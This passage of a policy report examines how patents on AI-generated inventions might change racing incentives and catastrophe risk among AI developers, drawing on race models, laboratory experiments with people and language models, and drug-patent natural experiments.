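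Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, which matters more when e is high, but it also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

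The table applies the authors' formulas with μ = 1.

| Probability of disaster | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 0% | 50% |
| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 60% | 80% |
| Two teams, all capabilities public | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams, all capabilities public | 67% | 83% |

Exclusive rights over AI-generated inventions would probably raise e, the gap in value between winning and losing. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the model's predicted chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

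The table also shows that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing capabilities can instead show teams that they are far apart, in which case they compete less. It also finds that for most parameter values, a race is as dangerous or more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead brings a larger chance of victory. Patents on AI-generated inventions could make a race more decisive by making even a short lead valuable.

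Teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues choose their safety level once, and the model does not include money. It therefore cannot show what a developer would do with extra income from patents.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

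When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and the conditional risk (the chance that AGI, once built, ends in catastrophe) rises. The economists also identify a critical number of firms above which firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway. The University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists teach, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

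*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can make now or later. For some combinations of competition and risk, firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and making the shared catastrophe larger does not stop them. Well-designed private liability can stop them, because a firm that is unsure how badly its system might fail has reason not to deploy without certification. Unlike liability, patent law does not make a developer pay for harm and only changes what it earns.

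Some people in the industry describe their position in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports on executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field, because they do not think they can safely slow down alone. Such statements are weak evidence for the models, since a company can call for rules in public while lobbying against them.

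More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number of firms. Extra resources lower the conditional risk when there are fewer firms than that number, because firms put some of those resources into safety, and raise it when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

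Patents could supply such resources. A developer that licenses drug patents while it is still building stronger models has more money for both speed and safety. In an industry with few firms, that income would make AGI arrive sooner but reduce the chance that it ends in catastrophe. In a crowded industry, AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to end in catastrophe. If patents also reduced the number of developers, they could turn a crowded industry into a concentrated one with more money, which is close to the combination Dziuda recommends.

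Two complications weaken this case for patents. The model's result concerns more resources for each firm, but patents would mostly enrich the firms with the best models. In the model, only income that arrives during the race counts as a resource. Income that a developer can expect only if it wins is a prize, and a bigger prize encourages speed. Much of the income from AI-generated inventions would come late, because a drug, for example, takes years to reach the market. Nobody has established whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

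### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the effects of the prize and the shared danger separately. The paper models what it calls the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

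Slowing down helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends longer running systems that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects into the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard of the takeoff period. A value of 1% means the total falls by 0.01. When labs put half of their computing power into capability research, added knowledge contributes about 10.8% to the value of a month and longer exposure subtracts about 2.6%, for a net value of 8.3% after rounding.

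A lab weighs this value against what it would lose by taking the month. The baseline has three labs. If no catastrophe happens, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π, worth 3B.

1. Delay postpones the lab's income. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, this costs 0.25% of what the lab expects to earn.
2. Delay also lowers the lab's chance of the prize, which starts at one in three. The parameter κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. At the baseline of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a month's delay costs about 1.7 percentage points of its chance. Losing 1.7% of a prize worth 3B costs 0.05B. The lab expects to earn 2B in all (B, plus a one-third chance of 3B), so the loss is 2.5% of its expected earnings.
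3. The month therefore costs the lab 2.75%. But its own model carries only a third of the industry's hazard, so the lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would. The lab accepts the month only if its full value is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle. For N labs and a discount rate r, a racing lab stops speeding up where the value of a month equals:

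Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π / (Π + NB)

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, 0.5 in the baseline. Labs that could bind each other to a common pace would accept a month of delay whenever it was worth more than 0.25%, because they would count the whole hazard and none would gain or lose a place in the race. Without such an agreement, the threshold rises to 8.3%. The hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from a developer's speed that falls on others, adds 0.5 percentage points, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5.

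The next table gives Gan's results for each case. Research cannot exceed 95% of computing power, because safety takes the other 5%.

| Case | Computing power in research | Takeoff period, in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs, baseline | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| κ halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| κ doubled | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
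| Prize unrelated to speed (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common pace for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe by 26 percentage points, while doubling κ raises it by only 6, because the labs are already moving fast and soon hit the 95% limit. If frontier AI resembled this baseline, a law that made leads less valuable would change the probability of catastrophe much more than one that made them more valuable.

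Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a hypothetical worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. Gan then sets κ to the value that makes the model reproduce that share, so the model cannot test whether labs race. It shows how much the prize would have to depend on speed for them to race that hard. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed behaviour.

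The contest for the prize accounts for more of the gap between racing and a common pace when AI is more dangerous. If full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, removing the contest while keeping the hazard externality closes 91% of the gap. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%, because the two forces multiply each other. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Patent law could change only the contest, so it could affect a smaller part of the problem when AI is less dangerous.

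### What stronger patents would do to the racing hurdle

Gan's model does not include patents, so applying it to them is this report's inference. If exclusive rights over AI-generated inventions doubled the prize for the leading lab from 3B to 6B, its share of industry value, π, would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, and the hurdle would rise from 8.3% to 10.8%. In Gan's calculations, a hurdle of 10.6% is enough to push labs to the 95% limit, so three labs would finish in 14.6 months, with an 81% probability of catastrophe.

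If the same rights drove one lab out, perhaps because it could not license what it needed, the hurdle for the two remaining labs would be 6.1% with a prize of 6B, which is lower than before the rights existed. Each lab would have one rival to take the prize from instead of two. It would also carry half of the industry's hazard instead of a third, so it would have more reason to care about the danger it adds. In this version of the model, the hurdle for two labs cannot exceed 8%, however large the prize, because π cannot exceed 1.

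The result depends on how the hazard from each lab's model changes with the number of labs. Gan's baseline splits a fixed total hazard among the labs, so when one leaves, each remaining lab's model becomes more dangerous. This makes markets of different sizes easier to compare, but it is an odd way to describe a lab going out of business. Gan also gives a version in which each lab's model carries the same hazard however many labs there are.

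| Case | Hurdle if labs split a fixed hazard | Hurdle if each lab's hazard is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs, prize of 3B | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Three labs, prize of 6B | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| Two labs, prize of 3B | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Two labs, prize of 6B | 6.1% | 9.2% |

In the right-hand column, two labs competing for the doubled prize race harder than three labs did for the original one. The industry could still be safer, because only two models might cause a catastrophe instead of three. A hurdle of 9.2% implies that labs put between 50% and 95% of their computing power into research, which gives a total probability of catastrophe between about 60% and 67%, against 75% in the baseline. This assumes that nobody takes over the departed lab's computing power. If the two remaining labs bought its data centres, they would move faster than calculated.

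Exclusive rights could also raise κ by rewarding short leads, and this may matter more than the size of the prize. With two labs, a prize of 6B and twice the baseline κ, the hurdle is 11.8% even in the more favourable column, and both labs race at the limit. In that case, the third lab's exit would not have slowed the race. The prospect of exit could also add to the pressure earlier on, because a lab has more to fear from being late if it expects the loser to go out of business.

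The rights might instead raise B, the value that every lab keeps, if losing labs still owned valuable patents. Doubling B while the prize stays at 3B lowers the hurdle for three labs to about 5.8%, because each lab has more to lose from a catastrophe and a smaller part of its earnings depends on winning. So stronger protection speeds up the race if it mainly rewards the leader, and slows it if the benefits are widely shared or if it removes a competitor without making a lead more decisive.

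These examples all assume large changes. If patents on AI-generated inventions increased the prize by only a tenth, the hurdle for three labs would rise from 8.3% to about 8.6%.

### Safety commitments that leave the prize alone

The US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Gan, each company promises four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

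In Gan's model, an agreement of this kind does not slow the race, because the racing hurdle stays the same. It can still lower the risk by making labs spend more on safety, but the labs undo part of the gain by speeding up. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow, leaving less for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also kept to a common pace, it would fall to 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would again speed up and undo between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

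The basic game fixes safety effort because it does not count customers' payments towards the labs' earnings. A lab free to choose would therefore move all its customer computing power into safety, which no real company would do. The model is therefore little help in predicting how much developers would choose to spend on safety if patents made them richer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose their safety spending, but they do not estimate how much firms would spend.

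One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

The size of the prize affects how rivals respond when one lab shows restraint. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and by speeding up if it is smaller. With three labs, the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline value of Π/B. Stronger patents could therefore speed up the race but also make rivals more likely to follow a lab that slowed down. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals also slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

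### Why denying patents is not the same as publishing everything

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the pressure to race would disappear without anyone enforcing a common pace. All labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance every lab's models and make all of them more dangerous, so each lab would take the whole hazard into account. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

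A ban on patenting AI-generated inventions would not necessarily put labs on a shared technological frontier, because a lab can still keep a better training method secret, and without patents it has one less reason to publish. Secrecy keeps the labs' frontiers separate, so they still race and still impose risks on others. A ban would reduce the reward for inventing drugs, which are easy to copy, much more than the reward for improving AI itself.

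Patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, which is as long as the entire takeoff period in Gan's baseline, and rivals still need a licence after that. Full publication would require a duty to disclose. Gan notes that real releases fall short of the ideal because labs publish late and keep some research private, and because foreign rivals read what they publish.

### Hidden progress

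Secrecy also makes it harder for labs to trust each other to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm can advance at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. Danger arises only when the more advanced firm's models are ahead of safety research. The firms can pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

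Whether firms can sustain pacing depends on the hazard a firm faces once it goes ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed is not an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, either outcome is possible, and the firms may race even though both would prefer to pace.

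Exclusive rights such as patents could shift these cutoffs. Suppose g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is constant at 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If patents raised only α, to 3, the cutoffs would move to 1 and 1.5, and pacing would become impossible at this hazard. If patents also raised β to 2, because a rival's patents hurt a firm as much as its own patents help it, the lower cutoff would stay at 0.5. Pacing would remain possible, but racing would be an equilibrium over a wider range of hazards.

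Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them. A firm that breaks the pace gains a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the delay, the bigger the lead. When the hazard is in the intermediate range and stays below the upper cutoff however far ahead a firm gets, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on unreleased models. Patent law could lengthen or shorten the delay. Denying patents encourages developers to hide their methods. Granting patents reduces what developers lose by disclosing, but they choose what to file, and filings are published late.

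*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a harsher case in which a firm that stops cannot start again. Each extra step raises the danger for both firms. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both always stop by the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the risk of disaster. That point is further out when market share depends more on being ahead. With the parameters of one of the paper's examples, doubling this dependence moves the point from about 3.5 to 4.7 units of technology. Patents that made a lead more decisive would also move it further out.

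If firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. But when firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can break an agreement to stop early, because each may be tempted to wait until the other has stopped. Only much faster detection restores the agreement. Patent records would be a poor way to detect a stop, since a lab that files nothing may have stopped or may be keeping its work secret.

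### Giving part of the prize away

If the prize drives the race, developers could agree to shrink the prize. Under a Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, companies promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits from advanced AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The clause works like a reduction in enmity, because a team that loses the race loses less when the winner spends part of its gains on causes that the losing team also values to some extent.

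Promising part of the prize to good causes can make the leading team much safer. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, everyone's capabilities are public, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If all teams promise half of the prize and regard the donations as a fifth as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.28 under the formula of Bova and colleagues, and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. The leader gives up part of its winnings but is much more likely to avoid a disaster and keep the rest. In a typical case with two firms, both gain from promising the entire prize if they regard the donations as no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster. Firms become more willing to make such promises as the race becomes more dangerous.

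The clause would cover profits from secrecy and a head start as well as from patents, unlike a change in patent law. In Gan's formula, if three labs gave away half of a prize of 3B and attached no value to the donations, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to about 5.8%. Refusing patents could lower the hurdle as much only if patents supplied half of the prize. A government could also grant exclusive rights, so that somebody pays to develop the inventions, and rely on the clause to limit the reward for being first.

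Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a single holdout would block it. They also assume that the winner keeps its promise, but the winner of a race for transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would enforce the clause.

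## What controlled experiments show about racing, sharing and exclusive rights

The race models assume that competitors calculate well. Experiments show what people do when they face the same trade-off, and they let researchers change one rule and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with AI companies. Two experiments from 2026 put people and language models in an AI race with a choice about safety. Older experiments give inventors exclusive rights, or make them share their work, and count what they invent. None of these experiments combines danger with a rule about ownership.

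### People in a race with a safety choice

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each race had a 20% chance of ending in each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Races lasted about nine and a half rounds on average.

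Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 token each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had taken the most steps at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. Losers faced no such risk.

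From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers had also predicted that participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant link.

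The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of now choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65%. The effect may be smaller. In a second analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

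The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, a player one step ahead had odds of choosing Unsafe about a quarter lower than a player who was level. This difference is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. The researchers also looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed. The experiment gives more support to the idea that recklessness spreads between competitors than to the idea that it comes from falling behind.

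### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared 60 players per model with the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 73% to 83% for three Google Gemini models. The researchers also sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among people, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

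The models also differed in what influenced their choices. In a statistical prediction of choices, the rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, which responded mainly to its position in the race. Raising the appetite for risk specified in a model's instructions from the lowest of six levels to the highest increased its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

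In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. These races do not isolate the effect of an extra competitor, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

Some of the models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested a small model outside the main seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The experiment's results could matter if companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, but they are poor evidence about how managers would choose, because one line of instructions changed the models' behaviour far more than any treatment changed people's.

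### The prize that neither experiment varied

Intellectual property rules change the size of the winner's reward and how much of it the loser can share. Both experiments kept the prize at 100 tokens and gave the loser nothing, so neither tested such a rule. However, the payoff formulas that Fernández Domingos and Han published can be used to calculate how a different prize would have changed the players' incentives. The table covers nine-round races, the average expected length, with a maximum risk of 60% and players who make the same choice every time.

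| Prize | Safe against a Safe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to the winner, as in the experiment | 59.0 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 50 to the winner | 34.0 | 28.6 | 5.4 | 17.2 |
| 70 to the winner, 30 to the loser | 59.0 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 27.2 |

When the winner takes everything, a player does best by copying the rival, so neither player has reason to switch if both play Safe or both play Unsafe. Halving the prize does not change this, but giving the loser 30 tokens does, because playing Safe then earns more whatever the rival does. If the maximum risk is only 10%, playing Unsafe earns more under all three prize schemes.

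The benefit of sharing depends on setbacks in the game never harming the loser, which would not be true of a catastrophe. If the winner's setback wiped out both players, a careful player facing a reckless one would expect 14.2 tokens instead of 35.4. Choosing Unsafe as well would raise that to 27.2 tokens if the second Unsafe developer added no further danger, but lower it to 10.9 if it added a separate risk of the same size. So a rule that lets losers share in the winner's inventions may or may not make the race safer, depending on how the developers' risks combine.

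Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which participants took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner, which suggests that the division of the prize matters in practice. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) compared a single large prize with the same money divided among the ten best entries, in a contest with 184 participants at a life sciences company. Proposals were significantly more novel under the single prize, and average quality did not differ significantly. Bolder choices in this contest could not endanger anyone.

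### Inventing with and without exclusive rights

Torrance and Tomlinson (2009), in *Patents and the Regress of Useful Arts*, built a computer game in which players invent products by combining up to five symbols. Some combinations are worth far more than others, and players find out which by trying them. The players were first-semester law students who had not studied patent law. They played in groups of five for 30 minutes and were paid $10 an hour, with a prize for the richest player in each group. Eight groups could patent their inventions, license them and sue each other. Another eight could either patent an invention or release it as open source, and a further eight played without any protection.

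| Average per game | Patents only | Patents or open source | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inventions | 84.2 | 76.8 | 103.0 |
| Products made | 316 | 323 | 659 |
| Game money per player | $7,703 | $10,210 | $41,230 |

Players without protection made about twice as many products and ended with at least four times as much money. The difference in the number of distinct inventions is less certain. It is statistically significant compared with the mixed system (p = 0.046) but not compared with patents alone (p = 0.128).

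The rules of the game worked against patents. The listed charges were $20 for a patent and $20 for each lawyer, so inventors had no research costs to recover, and patents never expired. The results show how much patents can get in the way when inventing is cheap, which is closer to using an invention machine than to building one. Torrance and Tomlinson later repeated the experiment with experts in patent law and open innovation. *Patent Expertise and the Regress of Useful Arts* reports no significant difference in innovation between the three systems, though the number of products made and the money earned still differed.

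Brüggemann, Crosetto and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights Hinder Sequential Innovation*, used a word game to study inventions that build on one another. At the University of Göttingen, 192 participants played in 48 groups of four over 25 periods. Players bought random letters for 2 tokens each and used them to make a three-letter word or add one letter to a word already on the board. Anyone who extended a word earned the value of the whole word, so turning "cat" into "chat" earned 9 tokens although the new letter was worth only 4. In half of the groups, players could charge others a fee for building on their words, up to the full value of the letters they had added.

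Among groups that could not chat, fees cut the total value created by 29%, from 288 tokens to 205. Among groups that could chat, the drop was 25%, from 252 to 189, and was only weakly significant (p = 0.094). Groups bought almost the same number of letters with and without fees, so the fees did not encourage investment. With fees, players started more new words, built fewer extensions on each one (3.4 instead of 4.7 in groups without chat), and returned more often to words they had started themselves. Some passed up profitable extensions to avoid paying. The average fee rose from 49% to 63% of the maximum without chat and from 59% to 69% with it.

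The right in this game was weak, because an owner could charge for the use of a word but could not refuse permission. Even at the highest fee, someone who extended a word still earned the value of the letter they added. The right resembles the claim to payment that lawmakers could grant instead of a full patent. Even this weak right reduced follow-on invention in the game. This suggests that licensing claims could slow capabilities research, since AI developers constantly build on earlier methods. They could also slow safety research if its techniques required a licence.

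Other laboratory results differ. Brüggemann and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Buchanan and Wilson in which players searched for valuable colours. Players created the most when their creations were protected, although prices also rose. Brüggemann and colleagues also cite a study in which patents made little difference to research behaviour. Players in these experiments are usually paid for inventing whether or not they own the result, which is when the case for patents is weakest.

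### Sharing work before it is finished

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, tested the timing of disclosure, which is a separate question from exclusive rights. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a programming contest website, with prizes for solving a problem in computational biology. According to the trial record kept by the Innovation Growth Lab, 733 people signed up and the prizes came to $18,000. The researchers matched participants by skill and randomly assigned them to one of three disclosure rules. For 245 people, every submission became visible to the others during the contest. For 244, submissions stayed hidden until the end, and the remaining group had a mixture of the two rules.

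With early disclosure, performance rose smoothly and participants converged on the best solutions, but they tried fewer approaches than under secrecy, where results were more uneven. An earlier version of the study, *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013), reports that fewer people took part under openness and that they put in less effort, but their average results were better.

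Openness weakened each contestant's incentive to work hard, as Gan's model predicts, but the group still improved faster because people copied whatever worked. If frontier developers responded the same way, publishing everything could reduce racing by each company while speeding up the industry's advance. A rule that made capability methods public would then have to be judged on both effects. For a rule that made safety methods public, the copying would be a benefit, with little downside except less variety in the methods developers try.

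### An experiment that would join them

The race experiments measure how careful people are when they compete, but their players own no inventions. In the patent experiments, people can own what they invent, and the experiments measure how much they invent, but none of the inventions are dangerous. Combining the results would require guessing how ownership affects care, which safety policymakers need to know.

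A single experiment could test this. Groups of three would race as in the game by Fernández Domingos and Han, but each step would produce an invention that others could build on, as in the word game. Unsafe choices would raise the risk of a disaster that left everyone in the group with nothing. The groups would differ in two ways.

The groups would differ first in ownership, with one version for each of the main legal options. Some groups would have no exclusive rights. Others would have rights that sometimes fail when a rival challenges them, as under the American human-conception rule. A third set would have secure rights, and a fourth would have only a claim to payment. The groups would also differ in disclosure. In some, rivals would see each invention at once. In others, the inventor would choose whether to publish it or keep it secret, and would have to publish to claim a right. This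 choice matters because inventors who are denied patents can still keep their inventions secret.

| What the experiment might find | Rule it would favour |
|---|---|
| Players with secure rights choose Unsafe more often, whether or not rivals see their inventions | Deny protection, or grant a claim to payment only |
| Rights that can fail reduce Unsafe choices as much as having no rights | Keep the human-conception rule |
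| Without rights, players hide their inventions and choose Unsafe more often | Grant protection openly, with early publication as a condition |
| Ownership and disclosure change invention but not care | Decide patent law on economic grounds and regulate safety directly |

The experiment would be cheap. In the existing race, raising the maximum risk from 10% to a higher level changed behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 150 people per condition, and somewhat more because players in a group influence each other. Eight conditions would need at least 1,200 people. Paying them the £7 maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han offered would cost about £8,400.

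### What players can tell us about companies

Small experiments are better at showing the direction of an effect than its size. The race lasted about 20 minutes and had a £2 prize, the Göttingen participants earned about €16 each, and the law students competed mostly with play money. Someone who risks £2 may choose the faster option out of boredom. A company risks its investors' money and its reputation, and its decisions pass through managers, lawyers and a board. Those checks could make it more careful than a player, but a prize worth billions could make it less careful.

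Results can also depend on who takes part. In *Innovation Experiments*, Boudreau and Lakhani list representativeness among the main difficulties of this kind of research. Their own contest did better than most, with skilled programmers working on a real problem for two weeks. Torrance and Tomlinson found that the patent system's apparent harm to innovation was no longer significant when experts played. A race experiment might likewise give different results with decision-makers at AI companies than with online volunteers, and running the missing experiment with both groups would show whether it does.

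## What happened when exclusive rights were granted, removed or lost

Laws, court rulings and expiry dates sometimes give exclusive rights to some inventions but not to similar ones, for reasons that have little to do with how good the inventions are. Economists treat these events as natural experiments. Unlike the laboratory games, they involve real companies and large sums of money. However, most concern drugs, genes or electronics, and none concerns AI-generated inventions.

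The studies address two separate questions: whether exclusivity attracts investment in making an invention and bringing it to market, and whether it holds back later work that builds on the invention.

### Drugs that lose their protection

The best evidence on investment comes from trials of new uses for existing drugs. A drug approved for one disease often helps with another, but a company has to pay for clinical trials to prove it. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to those trials when the company can no longer enforce its exclusive rights.

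US regulators approved metformin for diabetes in 1995, and cheap generic copies arrived in 2002. Cancer doctors then found tentative signs that it might prevent or treat tumours, but no company would pay for a proper trial. The patent office would probably have granted a patent on the new use, but the patent would have been worthless. Doctors could prescribe the generic, and the only people who would clearly have infringed were patients treating their own cancer. This problem does not exist before generics arrive, because one firm sells the drug and is paid for every use.

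In their model, a firm goes ahead if T × π is at least c, where c is the cost of bringing the invention to market, π is the yearly monopoly profit, and T is the expected number of years of monopoly. The firm picks secrecy or a patent, whichever gives the larger T:

- With secrecy, T = p × s × the sum of (δγη)^t over all years t after launch.
- With a patent, T = p × e × f × the sum of (δγ)^t from launch until the patent expires.

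Here p is the chance that the product works, s is the chance that the firm can sell it and still keep it secret, e is the chance that the law allows a patent, and f is the chance that the firm can enforce one. The other three terms reduce the value of later years. δ accounts for money being worth less later than now, γ for the chance that something better replaces the invention, and η for the chance that the secret gets out. If s is zero and either e or f is also zero, T is zero, and longer or broader patents will not help. Budish and colleagues call this a missing market.

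One study covered 990 drugs that the United States approved between 1985 and 2014. Ten years before protection ended, about 7% of the drugs gained approval for a new use that year. The share then fell each year and was roughly zero once protection had ended. Of 511 new uses, only 23 were approved after that point. Scientists remained interested in the drugs, as publicly funded papers stayed at about ten per drug per year throughout, but privately funded papers declined.

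In the year a drug's protection ended, approvals of combination pills containing the same ingredient more than doubled. A combination pill counts as a new drug with its own enforceable rights, so companies could still exclude rivals from selling it. The increase counts against the explanations that companies had run out of ideas by then or had rushed every good one to market before the deadline.

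The other test compares drugs with longer and shorter protection. Firms file their main patents before clinical trials begin, so a drug that needs long trials reaches the market with fewer years of protection left. The first patent gave about 5 years of protection to drugs at the low end of the sample and 15 years to those at the high end. Each extra year was associated with about 0.02 more new uses per drug, compared with an average of 0.52 new uses. This test assumes that the length of the trials is unrelated to a drug's potential for new uses. This may not hold, because a drug whose first trials were quick may also be quick to test on related diseases, which would make protection look more effective than it is. The collapse at expiry does not depend on this assumption.

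### Having a right matters more than having a long one

Investment nearly stops when protection disappears, but it responds weakly to how long protection lasts. On these estimates, it would take fifty more years of exclusivity to produce one more new use per drug. Doubling the average period would increase new uses by 35% to 49%, and halving the period would reduce them by roughly a fifth if the relationship is linear.

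Gupta (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about new drugs. Several patents of uncertain scope often cover one product, and as a result more novel drugs get longer monopolies, but the extensions increase drug development only minimally. Other estimates are larger. One study of cancer drugs found 7% to 23% more research for each year cut from the time to market, and a study of the 1995 change in patent terms found 66% more patent filings for each year added. Budish and colleagues think both estimates are probably too high, the first because it also reflects companies' impatience and the second because the 1995 reform changed much more than the patent term.

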